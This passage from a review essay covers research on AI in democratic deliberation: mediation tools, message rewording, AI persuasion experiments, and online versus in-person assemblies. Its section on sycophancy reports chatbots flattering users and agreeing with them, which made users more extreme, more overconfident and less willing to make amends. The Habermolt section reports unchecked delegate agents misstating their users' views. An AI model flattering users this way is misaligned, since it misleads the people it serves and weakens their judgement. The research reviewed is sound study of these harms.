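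The researchers also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Opinions shifted in the same direction across groups on five of nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, while views on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert witnesses or phase for gathering information, and its members exchanged text only with the machine, not with each other.

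### Agreement on a text

None of these experiments compared the Habermas Machine with people talking to each other, in person or online. Critics see this as the main problem. The technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra argues in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that people who only write to a machine are not deliberating. Sætra thinks disagreements and emotional reactions help people see what others value, and objects that the researchers never measured whether participants came to trust, respect or empathise with one another. A group could endorse a statement about the fuel tax without its members learning anything about each other.

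*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want discussion organised around reaching consensus. On this view, software that searches for the most acceptable wording may conflict with people's freedom to work out a position together.

The machine's designers, Tessler and colleagues, reply in an essay that common ground need not mean consensus. They define common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it deeply. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting. People could also accept a result they dislike because they think the process was fair. The designers describe the machine's statements as proposals for people to criticise, revise or reject.

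This answers the objection about consensus better than the one about understanding. The designers concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity between participants are largely absent from this kind of mediation. They call it an open question whether a good proposal needs them, and suggest that a policy may fail in practice without them. They also point out that people kept apart don't have to worry about what the others think of them, and that the method could include thousands of people, many of whom would never get a place at an in-person meeting. In surveys after the experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt unwanted pressure.

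Large-scale AI mediation is still mostly a plan, since the experiments stopped at groups of five. For 1,000 residents, the designers propose 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Participants could check the statement at every level. But a view held by one person in ten might be missing from most tables' statements, and the later rounds could not recover it. The designers also worry that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland texts. Everyone would still have to read, write and come back. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes to spare people this effort by having AI delegates deliberate for them.

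Researchers could examine Sætra's objection by giving the same question to groups meeting in person and groups using the machine, then asking participants a year later whether they still supported the result and what they thought of those who had disagreed. The original experiment's baseline, in which participants read other people's paragraphs, can't substitute for face-to-face discussion.

### Rewording messages

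Other systems let people talk to each other and change only the wording. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with people who did not want them stricter. The pairs chatted by text, and in some of them one person had an assistant running on GPT-3, a language model from 2020. At every other turn, before that person's message was sent, the assistant offered three alternatives. One restated the other person's point, one acknowledged it as a legitimate view, and one only made the message more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

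Duke Today's *Bridging Political Divides With Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which a supporter of gun control types "You are incredibly naive". The AI's suggestions include "I understand that you value guns" and "I appreciate that you want to protect democracy". People accepted about two thirds of the suggestions they received.

The assistant mainly benefited the partners of the people who used it. Partners of people who had received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", which covers respect for opponents' opinions and the effort to see things from their side. After four suggestions, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points, but only 44 percent of participants were in chats that lasted that long, and the estimate assumes that the suggestions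 did not affect who stayed. The people who used the assistant also scored higher on reciprocity, but they did not rate their conversations any better.

Views on gun laws changed no more with the assistant than without it. Argyle and colleagues find this reassuring because it suggests the software can improve a conversation without steering anyone's opinion. The effects had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later, as they had after most of the conversations between opponents.

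Reciprocity is closer to tolerance than warmth is, because it concerns whether opponents deserve a hearing, though it doesn't cover their other rights. It is also unclear what the partner learned about the sender. Someone who reads "I understand that you value guns" may feel understood and respond more generously, but GPT-3 wrote the sentence, and the sender may have clicked on it without understanding the reader's view. If the haulier later found out that software had written the commuter's most considerate messages, she might trust him less than if he had been rude.

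Newer evidence suggests that how people phrase their arguments does affect the replies. Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025), in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, used a language model to vary political texts on issues in the United States and Britain. Texts that combined better justification, a better tone and more willingness to compromise made high-quality replies 1.6 to 2 times as likely and made people more open to other views. As in the gun experiment, political attitudes did not change.

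### Questions before the discussion

An AI system can also prepare people for a discussion without taking part in it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed by text one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition in public places. Beforehand, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that ran on Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The researchers told the chatbot to stay neutral and ask questions. It asked people to set out their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how an opponent might reason. Others spent the seven minutes writing answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an irrelevant video.

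The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index. Groups that prepared with the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that wrote alone. Groups that wrote alone did no better than the video groups. In groups whose members disagreed, the chatbot's advantage over the video was 0.38. Groups that started on the same side showed no detectable gain.

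This bears on whether people benefit from being challenged or from having company. The chatbot asked follow-up questions about what a person had just written, and this worked better than writing alone, even without a human partner. Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than watching the video did, as Mercier and Sperber would expect. Goodin could reply that people using the chatbot were still deliberating within themselves, with a better prompt.

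The true effects may be smaller than the measured ones. By the formula used for the Finnish experiment, about 130 groups in each condition are enough to reliably detect a difference of 0.35 standard deviations. The measured effects are smaller than that, although the researchers' adjustments for differences between the groups make them somewhat easier to detect. When a study has only a moderate chance of detecting an effect, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large.

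Gemma 4 also graded the discussions, which raises another problem. People who have just spent seven minutes with a model may pick up phrasing that the same model scores highly. The researchers compared its scores with those of a different Google model and had people check 108 messages. They report good agreement, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone, and a better understanding of opponents' reasons than either other group. These gains were small, around 0.15 standard deviations. Most of the differences between the three conditions disappeared after the discussion. The total change in opinion was about the same in all three, but more of it came early with the chatbot. Li and colleagues suggest that the chatbot gave people part of what a discussion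 offers before it began, which would mean that the others got much the same benefit from talking to two strangers for a few minutes.

### Hearing from people on the losing side

Democracies depend on people accepting votes that go against them. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tried to make this easier with two tools. The first was a 45-minute spoken interview in which GPT-4o asked people about their lives and their views on work. The second was a map of the people interviewed. GPT-4.1 estimated from each transcript how strongly the person would support a proposal, such as a $30 minimum hourly wage. Users could click on a person on the map to read a short biography and hear extracts in that person's own voice.

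The researchers randomly assigned 181 Americans to do the interview, use the map, do both or do neither. Everyone voted on three proposals, and the result went against them each time. People who used only the map trusted the decisions 0.71 standard deviations more than those who did neither. They also said they understood the decisions better, and found the other participants more rational and more deserving of respect. Among people who had done the interview, the map added only about 0.18 standard deviations to trust. The interview made people feel more heard, but it may also have made them more invested in the outcome and so more annoyed when they lost.

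The map did not make people noticeably more curious about the others or more willing to talk to them. One participant said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story". Other participants found that voices made the people behind the opinions seem real, which fits the experiments where hearing a speaker improved opponents' impressions of that person.

The comparison group saw only a proposal and a verdict, so almost any explanation might have raised their trust. Each condition also had fewer than 50 people, so every estimate has a wide margin of error.

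The researchers had fixed every result in advance, because people examine a process most closely when they lose. They also chose which profiles each user saw, so that support on the map matched the verdict. One participant suspected that the percentages were not real, but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording. The profiles were genuine, but the selection was not neutral, so the map raised trust in a process that did not deserve it. An organiser might gain the same trust with such a tool whether or not they used it honestly.

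### Students who disagree

Sway, the only one of these systems built for regular use in classrooms, combines a moderator with a rewording tool. The philosophers Simon Cullen and Nicholas DiBella developed it at Carnegie Mellon University and describe it in *Philosophers Develop AI-Based Teaching Tool to Promote Constructive Disagreement*. The platform pairs students who disagree about a topic their teacher has chosen. An assistant called Guide joins their text chat, asks for clarification, points out hidden assumptions and supplies facts. If a student writes something unconstructive, the platform suggests another way to put it. Students can reject the suggestion, but Guide then intervenes. Teachers can't read the chats, and students can't paste text into them. If two students who agree have to be paired, one plays devil's advocate with Guide's help.

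About 250 students on a sociology of gender course at the University of California, Los Angeles, used Sway to discuss subjects including whether misogyny explained Kamala Harris's defeat. Most rated their chats "Good" or "Awesome", and nearly all said their partner had been respectful. The platform had flagged only 0.3 percent of all the messages students had sent as potentially unconstructive. But no comparison group chatted without the AI, and the earlier experiments found that two strangers who disagree are usually polite anyway.

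Heterodox Academy (2026), an organisation that promotes open debate in universities, reports that more than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions had used the platform by 2026. *Now I Want to Listen More*, a sociology teacher's account, describes using it in two large lecture courses and a seminar alongside other activities meant to encourage dialogue, so it is hard to say which of them helped.

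One reader of Cullen and DiBella's announcement doubted that students should learn to disagree by text, protected from everything that makes disagreement in person difficult. Cullen replied that much of students' working lives will take place in text, and that some students speak more freely when they are not face to face and have time to compose an answer. He also pointed to the cost of human moderators. Wages for assistants and graders on a course he taught came to around $40,000, and the course could take at most a few hundred students. He argued that for most teachers the alternative to Sway is a large class with no regular guided discussion.

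Cullen and DiBella hope that students will use these skills when they argue in person, and they plan to test this. One teacher had students use Sway every week to prepare for a seminar, which avoids part of the problem because the students still have to talk face to face.

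## Experiments in which AI replaces the other person

On Sway, an AI assistant helps two students argue with each other. In other researchers' experiments, a person argues with an AI instead. In most of these experiments the AI is instructed to change the person's mind, and in nearly all of them the person and the AI type to each other, so they test persuasion by text more than deliberation.

### Conspiracy beliefs

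In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known of these experiments in *Science*. About 2,200 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. They then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had told to argue them out of the belief. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 sampled claims by the AI to be true and one misleading. The result surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people hold such beliefs to meet emotional needs or show loyalty to a group, and that evidence would hardly shift them.

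In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out why they work. In their first experiment, 1,290 believers rated their confidence in their theory from 0 to 100 before and after talking to GPT-4.

| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| nothing (standard conversation) | 10.9 points |
| told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
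| roughly halved the length of the AI's replies | 13.8 |
| warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only banning facts and arguments clearly weakened the effect. With about 130 people in each variant, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so the other features may still matter somewhat.

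Without facts, the AI turned to analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. The canvassing experiments found nearly the opposite, with personal stories reducing prejudice and arguments alone having no effect. The difference in topic may explain this, since whether the moon landing happened is a question of fact, while hostility to unauthorised immigrants depends partly on whether people can imagine their lives. Canvassers can also tell stories from their own lives, which an AI cannot do.

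A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether the back-and-forth was necessary. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, by 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons, and by 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. The single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the effect, with an interval from 58 to 101 percent. This helps to separate the value of being challenged from the value of having company, because a single reply challenges a person's reasons but provides little company. It also suggests that Goodin's solitary reader could do well, provided the reading answers the reader's own views.

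Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, only 23 percent ended below it after the full conversation, so most still thought the theory more likely true than false.

### Whether the partner has to seem human

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether people listen to a chatbot because they think it has no side. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but some were told they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Conspiracy beliefs fell by about 10 points and other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. Neither the label nor a more human-like way of writing made a significant difference. The deception only partly worked, as 45 percent of the expert group later described their partner as human and 21 percent suspected an AI.

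A later experiment on beliefs about Covid-19 contradicts this. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited British and American people with negative attitudes to the Covid vaccine. The researchers expected the AI label to work better, because people might fear losing face in front of another human. But conspiracy belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among people who thought their partner was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The second group also rated their partner as more neutral and less threatening. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of AI, especially on health matters.

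To make the AI seem human, the researchers added spelling mistakes and delays and ran the study only in office hours. They then excluded 87 people who had doubted that their partner was human. If those people were the hardest to persuade, the reported gap between the human and AI labels is too large. If none of the 87 had changed their belief, the average fall for everyone given the human label would have been about 8.8 points, not far above the 7 points for the AI label.

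In both experiments an AI wrote the words in every condition, so they can't show whether an actual person would have done as well.

### Debaters against machines

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

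| Persuader | Average shift compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and length | about 9.7 |

The last row suggests that AI is more persuasive mainly because it supplies more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a similar pace, it did no better than the coached debaters.

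Nobody spoke in this experiment, which matters for comparing it with meeting in person. At 150 words a minute, a debater could have said nearly 240 words in the time it took to type 54. An AI speaking aloud would also have to keep to a pace that listeners can follow. Much of the AI's advantage may therefore come from people having to type, and it could shrink or disappear face to face.

### Why persuasion is not better reasoning

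A large shift in opinion is evidence of persuasion but not of better reasoning. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. For GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month.

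The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, although the results so far look like people responding sensibly to evidence. Someone who hears twenty-five claims in nine minutes can't check many of them and may reasonably, but on this evidence mistakenly, take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

The more basic problem is that the experimenter chooses which way the AI argues. Suppose Anna and Ben both begin with a support score of 50 for the fuel tax, and a coin toss decides that an AI argues for it with Anna and against it with Ben. If each moves ten points toward the AI's side, Anna ends at 60 and Ben at 40. Both may have heard only true statements, but the 20-point gap between them comes from the coin toss, not from anything about the tax.

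*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, in which a chatbot argued openly against each person's existing opinion. A single conversation moved supporters against the policy by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents toward it by 0.22. If the evidence favours one side, the chatbot moved one of these groups away from it. Both groups may also have become better informed about the side they had neglected, which Mill would approve of, but the opinion scores don't measure that.

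Distinguishing the two would take a measure of considered opinion change. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions, but measuring action doesn't solve the problem, because someone can sign a petition without understanding it. The conspiracy experiments are easier to interpret because most of the theories are false, so a fall in belief usually brings people closer to the truth. But researchers have also used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so the method can move people away from the truth too.

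Most of this research pays people to have an argument. Velez and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when people aren't paid to argue. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let 3,160 Americans get used to it for four weeks, and then paid them to have at least ten conversations with it a week for eight weeks. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Participants were asked to have at least 80 conversations each, but basic income came up in an average of only three when the chatbot argued for it and two when it argued against. For four in ten people, the subject never came up. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument.

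That is reassuring about secret manipulation, at least by a chatbot that waits for an opening. It is less encouraging for anyone who hopes chatbots will expose people to opposing views in ordinary use, because the person has to sit down to argue, which the town hall at least gets people to do.

### Arguing about Ukraine and immigration

The fullest evidence on attitudes to opponents comes from Hruschka and Appel (2026), *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence*. In two experiments, 1,035 Americans chatted with an AI. One version of the chatbot argued firmly and directly against the person's view on one of four divisive topics, such as gun regulation or American aid to Ukraine. Another also argued against the person's view but acknowledged other views and asked questions. A third chatted about something non-political.

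People who faced either kind of counterargument ended with less extreme views than those who chatted about something else. Those who talked to the open, questioning chatbot also felt warmer toward human opponents and recognised more clearly that their own knowledge had limits. They were also more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them, which is the effect closest to tolerance.

The added warmth is a little puzzling because, in the experiment by Combs and colleagues, people did not warm to the other party when the app hid their partner's party, and a chatbot has no party. Perhaps people saw that someone could hold the opposing view politely, or perhaps a partner who took them seriously put them in a more generous mood. An experiment with a chatbot that was equally open but agreed with the user would help decide between these explanations.

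*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, by the economist Johannes Walter (2025), reports two experiments, the first of which was also about aid to Ukraine. GPT-4o tried to move 393 Americans toward the middle of a seven-point scale, "keep the current level of support". With another 418 people, it was told to confirm whatever they already thought. In the first group, 33 percent moved toward the middle, compared with 9 percent in the second, and a significant difference remained a month later. The first group also reported a better understanding of their opponents than the second group did, but no warmer feelings toward them.

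Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object to treating a move to the middle as success. Someone who goes from 7 to 4 may have reconsidered, but may also have tired of arguing or deferred to a partner who sounded authoritative. What counts as the middle also depends on events, since "the current level" of aid to Ukraine could be generous one year and small the next.

Walter's second experiment is the most useful for comparing AI and human partners because it included ordinary opponents. Some Americans discussed whether to reduce immigration, either with GPT-4o or by text with a participant from the other side. Others only read the arguments that both kinds of partner could use. The human partners were secretly told to move the other person toward the middle and could earn a dollar for doing so.

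According to the abstract, all three methods reduced polarization by roughly 10 percentage points, but the results are less uniform. On the seven-point scale, people moved toward the middle by 0.24 after reading, 0.14 after talking to the AI and 0.10 after talking to a person. The change after talking to a person was not significant, and neither were the differences between the methods. Reading did at least as well as either conversation, as Goodin would expect. Walter also reports that people who felt they had learned more moved further toward the middle, but another regression in the paper shows an equally large link in the opposite direction, so it is unsafe to rely on either.

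Feelings toward opponents rose by 2.5 points out of 100 after the AI chat and fell by 2.7 after the human one, a significant difference that seems to favor the AI. But the groups started at different levels. Before the conversation, people in the human group rated their opponents at 57, while those in the AI group rated them at 48. Afterwards the human group was still warmer, at about 54 compared with 50.

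The right comparison depends on why the groups began so far apart. Walter attributes the gap to people already knowing they would talk to a live person and feeling warmer toward opponents in anticipation. If so, that early warmth is part of the effect of having a human partner, and the human group did better overall. If instead the people who most disliked opponents dropped out when they learned about the live chat, the starting gap reflects who stayed, and the AI did better. Even if the AI did better, a paid stranger hiding a goal is a poor substitute for the haulier, who says what she wants and why.

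Walter also had participants divide a dollar with someone from the other side. They gave 20 to 25 cents on average in all three groups, and the experiment could reliably detect only differences of more than about 7 cents.

### Feeling heard by a machine

People often trust those who listen to them. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak tested whether AI can make people feel heard. People who described a difficult situation felt more heard after reading a reply written by AI than after reading one written by a person. However, they felt less heard when they believed the reply came from AI.

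Walter's participants knew whether they were talking to an AI and still felt that it addressed their concerns better than a human opponent did. Both results can be true, because a good answer to each point may satisfy someone who wants information, while someone in distress wants another person to know how they feel.

People who know that their partner is an AI may still not know which side it favors. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people who had come to see a chatbot as politically biased found it less persuasive. They were also 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions, and they trusted chatbots in general slightly less.

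These findings concern trust in the AI. None of the experiments measured whether talking to an AI makes people trust other people more, as meeting an opponent seemed to do in Germany. Any such effect would also have to work differently, because when a haulier feels heard by a chatbot, no commuter has heard her, and the commuters have no more reason to take her seriously than before.

### Chatbots that agree too much

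An AI opponent is useful only if it keeps opposing the user, and sycophancy tends to make chatbots agree instead. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Steve Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics. Brief conversations with a chatbot that agreed with people made them more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the reverse effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and saw it as unbiased, but saw the challenging one as biased.

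Together with the experiment on perceived bias, this suggests that a chatbot that challenges people well may seem biased to them, which would make it less persuasive and make them less willing to repeat the exercise. Hruschka and Appel's questioning chatbot may avoid this problem, because it kept disagreeing with people while making them more willing to have such conversations.

The harm extends to private disputes. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants who discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. A commuter who complains about hauliers to such a model could become less willing to listen to them.

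A few minutes of agreement from a chatbot may do little to change people's views. In Walter's experiment, a chatbot confirmed people's views on Ukraine for six minutes. Afterward, 84 percent gave the same answer as before, and those who moved were slightly more likely to move toward the middle than away from it. But people whose chatbot agreed with them enjoyed the conversation more and trusted the chatbot more than people whose chatbot argued with them, so they might well choose an agreeing chatbot again.

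CONSIDER, a prototype by Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, tries to prevent sycophancy by dividing the work among several AI agents. One asks what the user believes about an issue such as abortion, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to correct. A second turns the summary into a fixed opposing position, with its own values and points it will not concede. A third argues for that position, asks questions, and tries to find out whether the dispute is about facts or values. Others then analyse the conversation, including how far the user admitted uncertainty. The prototype aims to help users understand their own values and where they differ from someone else's, whether or not they change their minds.

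Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but it has not been tested with ordinary users, so nobody knows whether it works as intended. In discussion, the designers and experts identified several dangers. Users might treat the exchange as a contest, become more entrenched, or gradually replace their own wording of their beliefs with the AI's. They might also come to prefer the AI to people because it is always available and never thinks badly of them. The designers present CONSIDER as preparation for conversations with people, so one test is whether users have more or fewer of those conversations afterwards.

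### How alike the answers are

How much it helps to ask several chatbots for their opinions depends on how correlated their mistakes are, which is the ρ in the formula for the variance of an average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

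Answers to open questions show the same pattern. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers were versions of two ideas, that time is a river and that time is a weaver, whereas ten people in a town hall would probably come up with more than two.

On *Habermolt*, a public website, this affects opinions that are supposed to belong to different people. An AI agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on its own, where it writes an opinion for the user, proposes group statements and ranks everyone's proposals. By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 deliberations among 159 agents.

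The designers used software to score how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with 1 meaning practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745 on average, and those written after the user was interviewed on the topic scored 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview opened with the same four words. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747), and agents with longer notes about their users wrote no more distinctive opinions. Agents seem to fall back on what a language model would say about the topic when their notes don't show what the user would say. The comparison between opinions written with and without interviews is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people interviewed may have had more unusual views.

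Users could correct their agents, but of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site, only 8 ever revised one, although the site emailed users every week about something their agent had done. An agent that nobody checks can misstate its user's view indefinitely. The designers also leave open whether this kind of deliberation can change the people it represents, since they are absent while it happens. If a haulier's agent and a commuter's agent agreed on a slower phase-in, neither the haulier nor the commuter would know why the other had given way.

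### Comparisons with a person in the same room

None of these studies compares an AI interlocutor with a person in the same room.

- **Reasoning:** the human persuaders in the experiments by Walter and by Hackenburg and colleagues typed, and the main outcome was opinion change. It is unknown whether people learn more, or can give better reasons, after an hour with an AI than after an hour across a table from an opponent.
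- **Tolerance:** the nearest comparison is Walter's, with its disputed starting point and its human partners on a text chat. None of the experiments asked whether people would grant their opponents the same rights as themselves.
- **Trust:** there is neither a comparison with meeting in person nor a measure of trust in other people.

Results from separate studies don't give a fair comparison of human and AI partners. Germans who met an opponent were 0.28 standard deviations less hostile a week later, whereas Walter's AI chat raised warmth by roughly 0.1 immediately afterwards. But the Germans talked for over two hours, had volunteered to meet an opponent, and answered different questions.

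A direct test would need at least four groups with the same materials and time. One would talk to a human opponent in a room, one would type to a human opponent, one would type to an AI, and one would read and think alone. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between any two groups, researchers would need about 700 people in each, and somewhat more to allow for people talking in pairs. They would also have to measure everyone's feelings about opponents before telling anyone whether they would meet a person, because in Walter's experiment those feelings may have changed as soon as people found out.

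## Surveys of participants and the public

Everyone in the experiments had agreed to take part, often for pay. Surveys also reach people who would refuse to join an experiment, and people who joined discussions that no researcher organised. Surveys are weak evidence of how a channel affects people, because respondents chose their own discussions and describe them from memory. They are better evidence of who takes part and what keeps others away.

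### Meetings and message boards in 2003

Baek, Wojcieszak and Delli Carpini analysed a telephone survey of Americans from February and March 2003. Interviewers asked whether people had attended a meeting about a public issue since the start of 2002, and whether they had joined a chat room, message board or other online group to discuss one. Of 1,001 randomly chosen adults, 25 percent had been to a meeting and 4 percent had taken part online. The interviewers questioned another 500 people who had been to meetings. Across both samples, 674 people had deliberated only in person, 82 both in person and online, and 23 only online.

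The people who deliberated online were about four years younger on average than those who only went to meetings, and more often men. The researchers also report that they were more often white, but this is based mainly on the 23 online-only participants, 20 of whom were white, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Most of the online deliberators also went to meetings, so Baek and colleagues conclude that online discussion supplements meetings rather than replacing them. But the 500 extra respondents were chosen because they had been to meetings, which inflates the overlap. Among the randomly chosen adults, 4 percent, or about 40 people, had deliberated online. The 23 people who deliberated only online must all be in this group, so slightly more than half of its members had been to no meeting. This gives some support to the hope that online discussion reaches people who would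 never travel to a meeting, although the online-only group was also the least keen to take part again.

The 82 people who had done both answered the same questions about their most recent discussion of each kind. The answers are averages on a scale from 0 to 10, except for the decisions.

| Answers of the 82 | In person | Online | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part out of duty | 8.1 | 6.0 | yes |
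| Took part because someone asked | 5.2 | 3.0 | yes |
| Heard a wide range of viewpoints | 4.8 | 6.6 | yes |
| Felt they understood different views better | 6.0 | 5.9 | no |
| Felt angry | 3.5 | 3.9 | no |
| Group reached a decision | 65% | 34% | yes |
| Likely to take part again | 9.3 | 8.5 | yes |

According to the paper's abstract, online deliberation generates more negative emotions, but the gap in anger among these 82 people could easily be due to chance. In the researchers' other analysis of the same interviews, 3.5 and 3.9 are the figures for anxiety, and anger is slightly lower online.

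In that second analysis, the three researchers argue that comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals, so any remaining difference must come from the format. The comparison does remove those differences, but the 82 people also chose different discussions online and face to face. A haulier might go to the village hall to settle the route of a bypass and argue about Iraq with strangers on a message board. The meeting is more likely to end in a decision, and she is more likely to attend out of duty, but moving it online might change neither. The researchers accept that topics may have differed, and reply that the format would still be the indirect cause if it led people to different topics. That is a fair reply about everyday talk, but it doesn't help an organiser who has already picked the topic.

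In the second analysis, online participants who saw the others as demographically diverse also tended to say they understood different viewpoints better. In person, participants who saw more diversity tended to report more anger and anxiety, but not better understanding. This would be consistent with Sanders's worry about what happens when people can see who is speaking, but the statistical model fitted the online answers poorly, and 82 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

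Memory is also a problem, because the discussion could have taken place more than a year before the interview. People probably remember an evening on a message board less well than a meeting that decided something. The researchers point out that interviewers asked about the meeting first, so some people may have been tired by the time they described the online discussion.

The 2003 survey is mainly of historical interest, because about a quarter of those who only went to meetings had no internet connection, and online discussion at the time meant typing to strangers.

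### Assemblies that moved from a hotel to a screen

The pandemic allowed a better within-person comparison, because the same people discussed the same topic in both modes. Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly of 108 people, met for three weekends at a Birmingham hotel in early 2020 and then for three more online. After the second online weekend, Involve, a charity that helped to run it, asked members where an assembly should ideally meet. According to Involve's *Online or offline?*, 70 replied. 51 percent wanted a mixture, 46 percent wanted every meeting in person, and two people wanted everything online. Equipment seemed to matter, as 38 percent of those who had joined by computer wanted every meeting in person, compared with 56 percent of those on smartphones and all of the three or so who had dialled in by phone and could see nobody.

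Several members said that conversations over meals gave them ideas and made them more open when discussions resumed. But one member noticed that outside the sessions, where no seating plan mixed them, people tended to join those who thought like them. Another thought that more people spoke up online because they were less afraid of a negative reaction.

This was an informal survey of people who had already met, and several of them said that the online weekends worked because of the first one. It can't show what an assembly of strangers who never meet would think. It also left out people who could not have travelled to Birmingham, who might well have voted for "all online".

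The Citizens' Assembly of Scotland moved online too, after a six-month pause. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* reports that some members found it easier to engage online and others harder, but that they shared a regret at losing the social side. Most members stayed on, and satisfaction remained high. Activities took longer online and the organisers shortened the weekends, leaving less time to develop recommendations. Women spoke less than men in the early plenary sessions, but the gap narrowed in later ones. The later weekends were online, but the organisers had also been encouraging women to speak, so the move online may not explain the change.

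Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who developed the Stanford platform, write in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* that they have not managed to replicate online the camaraderie of coffee breaks and shared meals. The social side of meeting may also affect who attends. In *Nonparticipation in democratic assemblies*, a survey in three Swiss communities, people said they would be more likely to attend an assembly whose design stressed its communal character.

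### What Germans expect of AI facilitators

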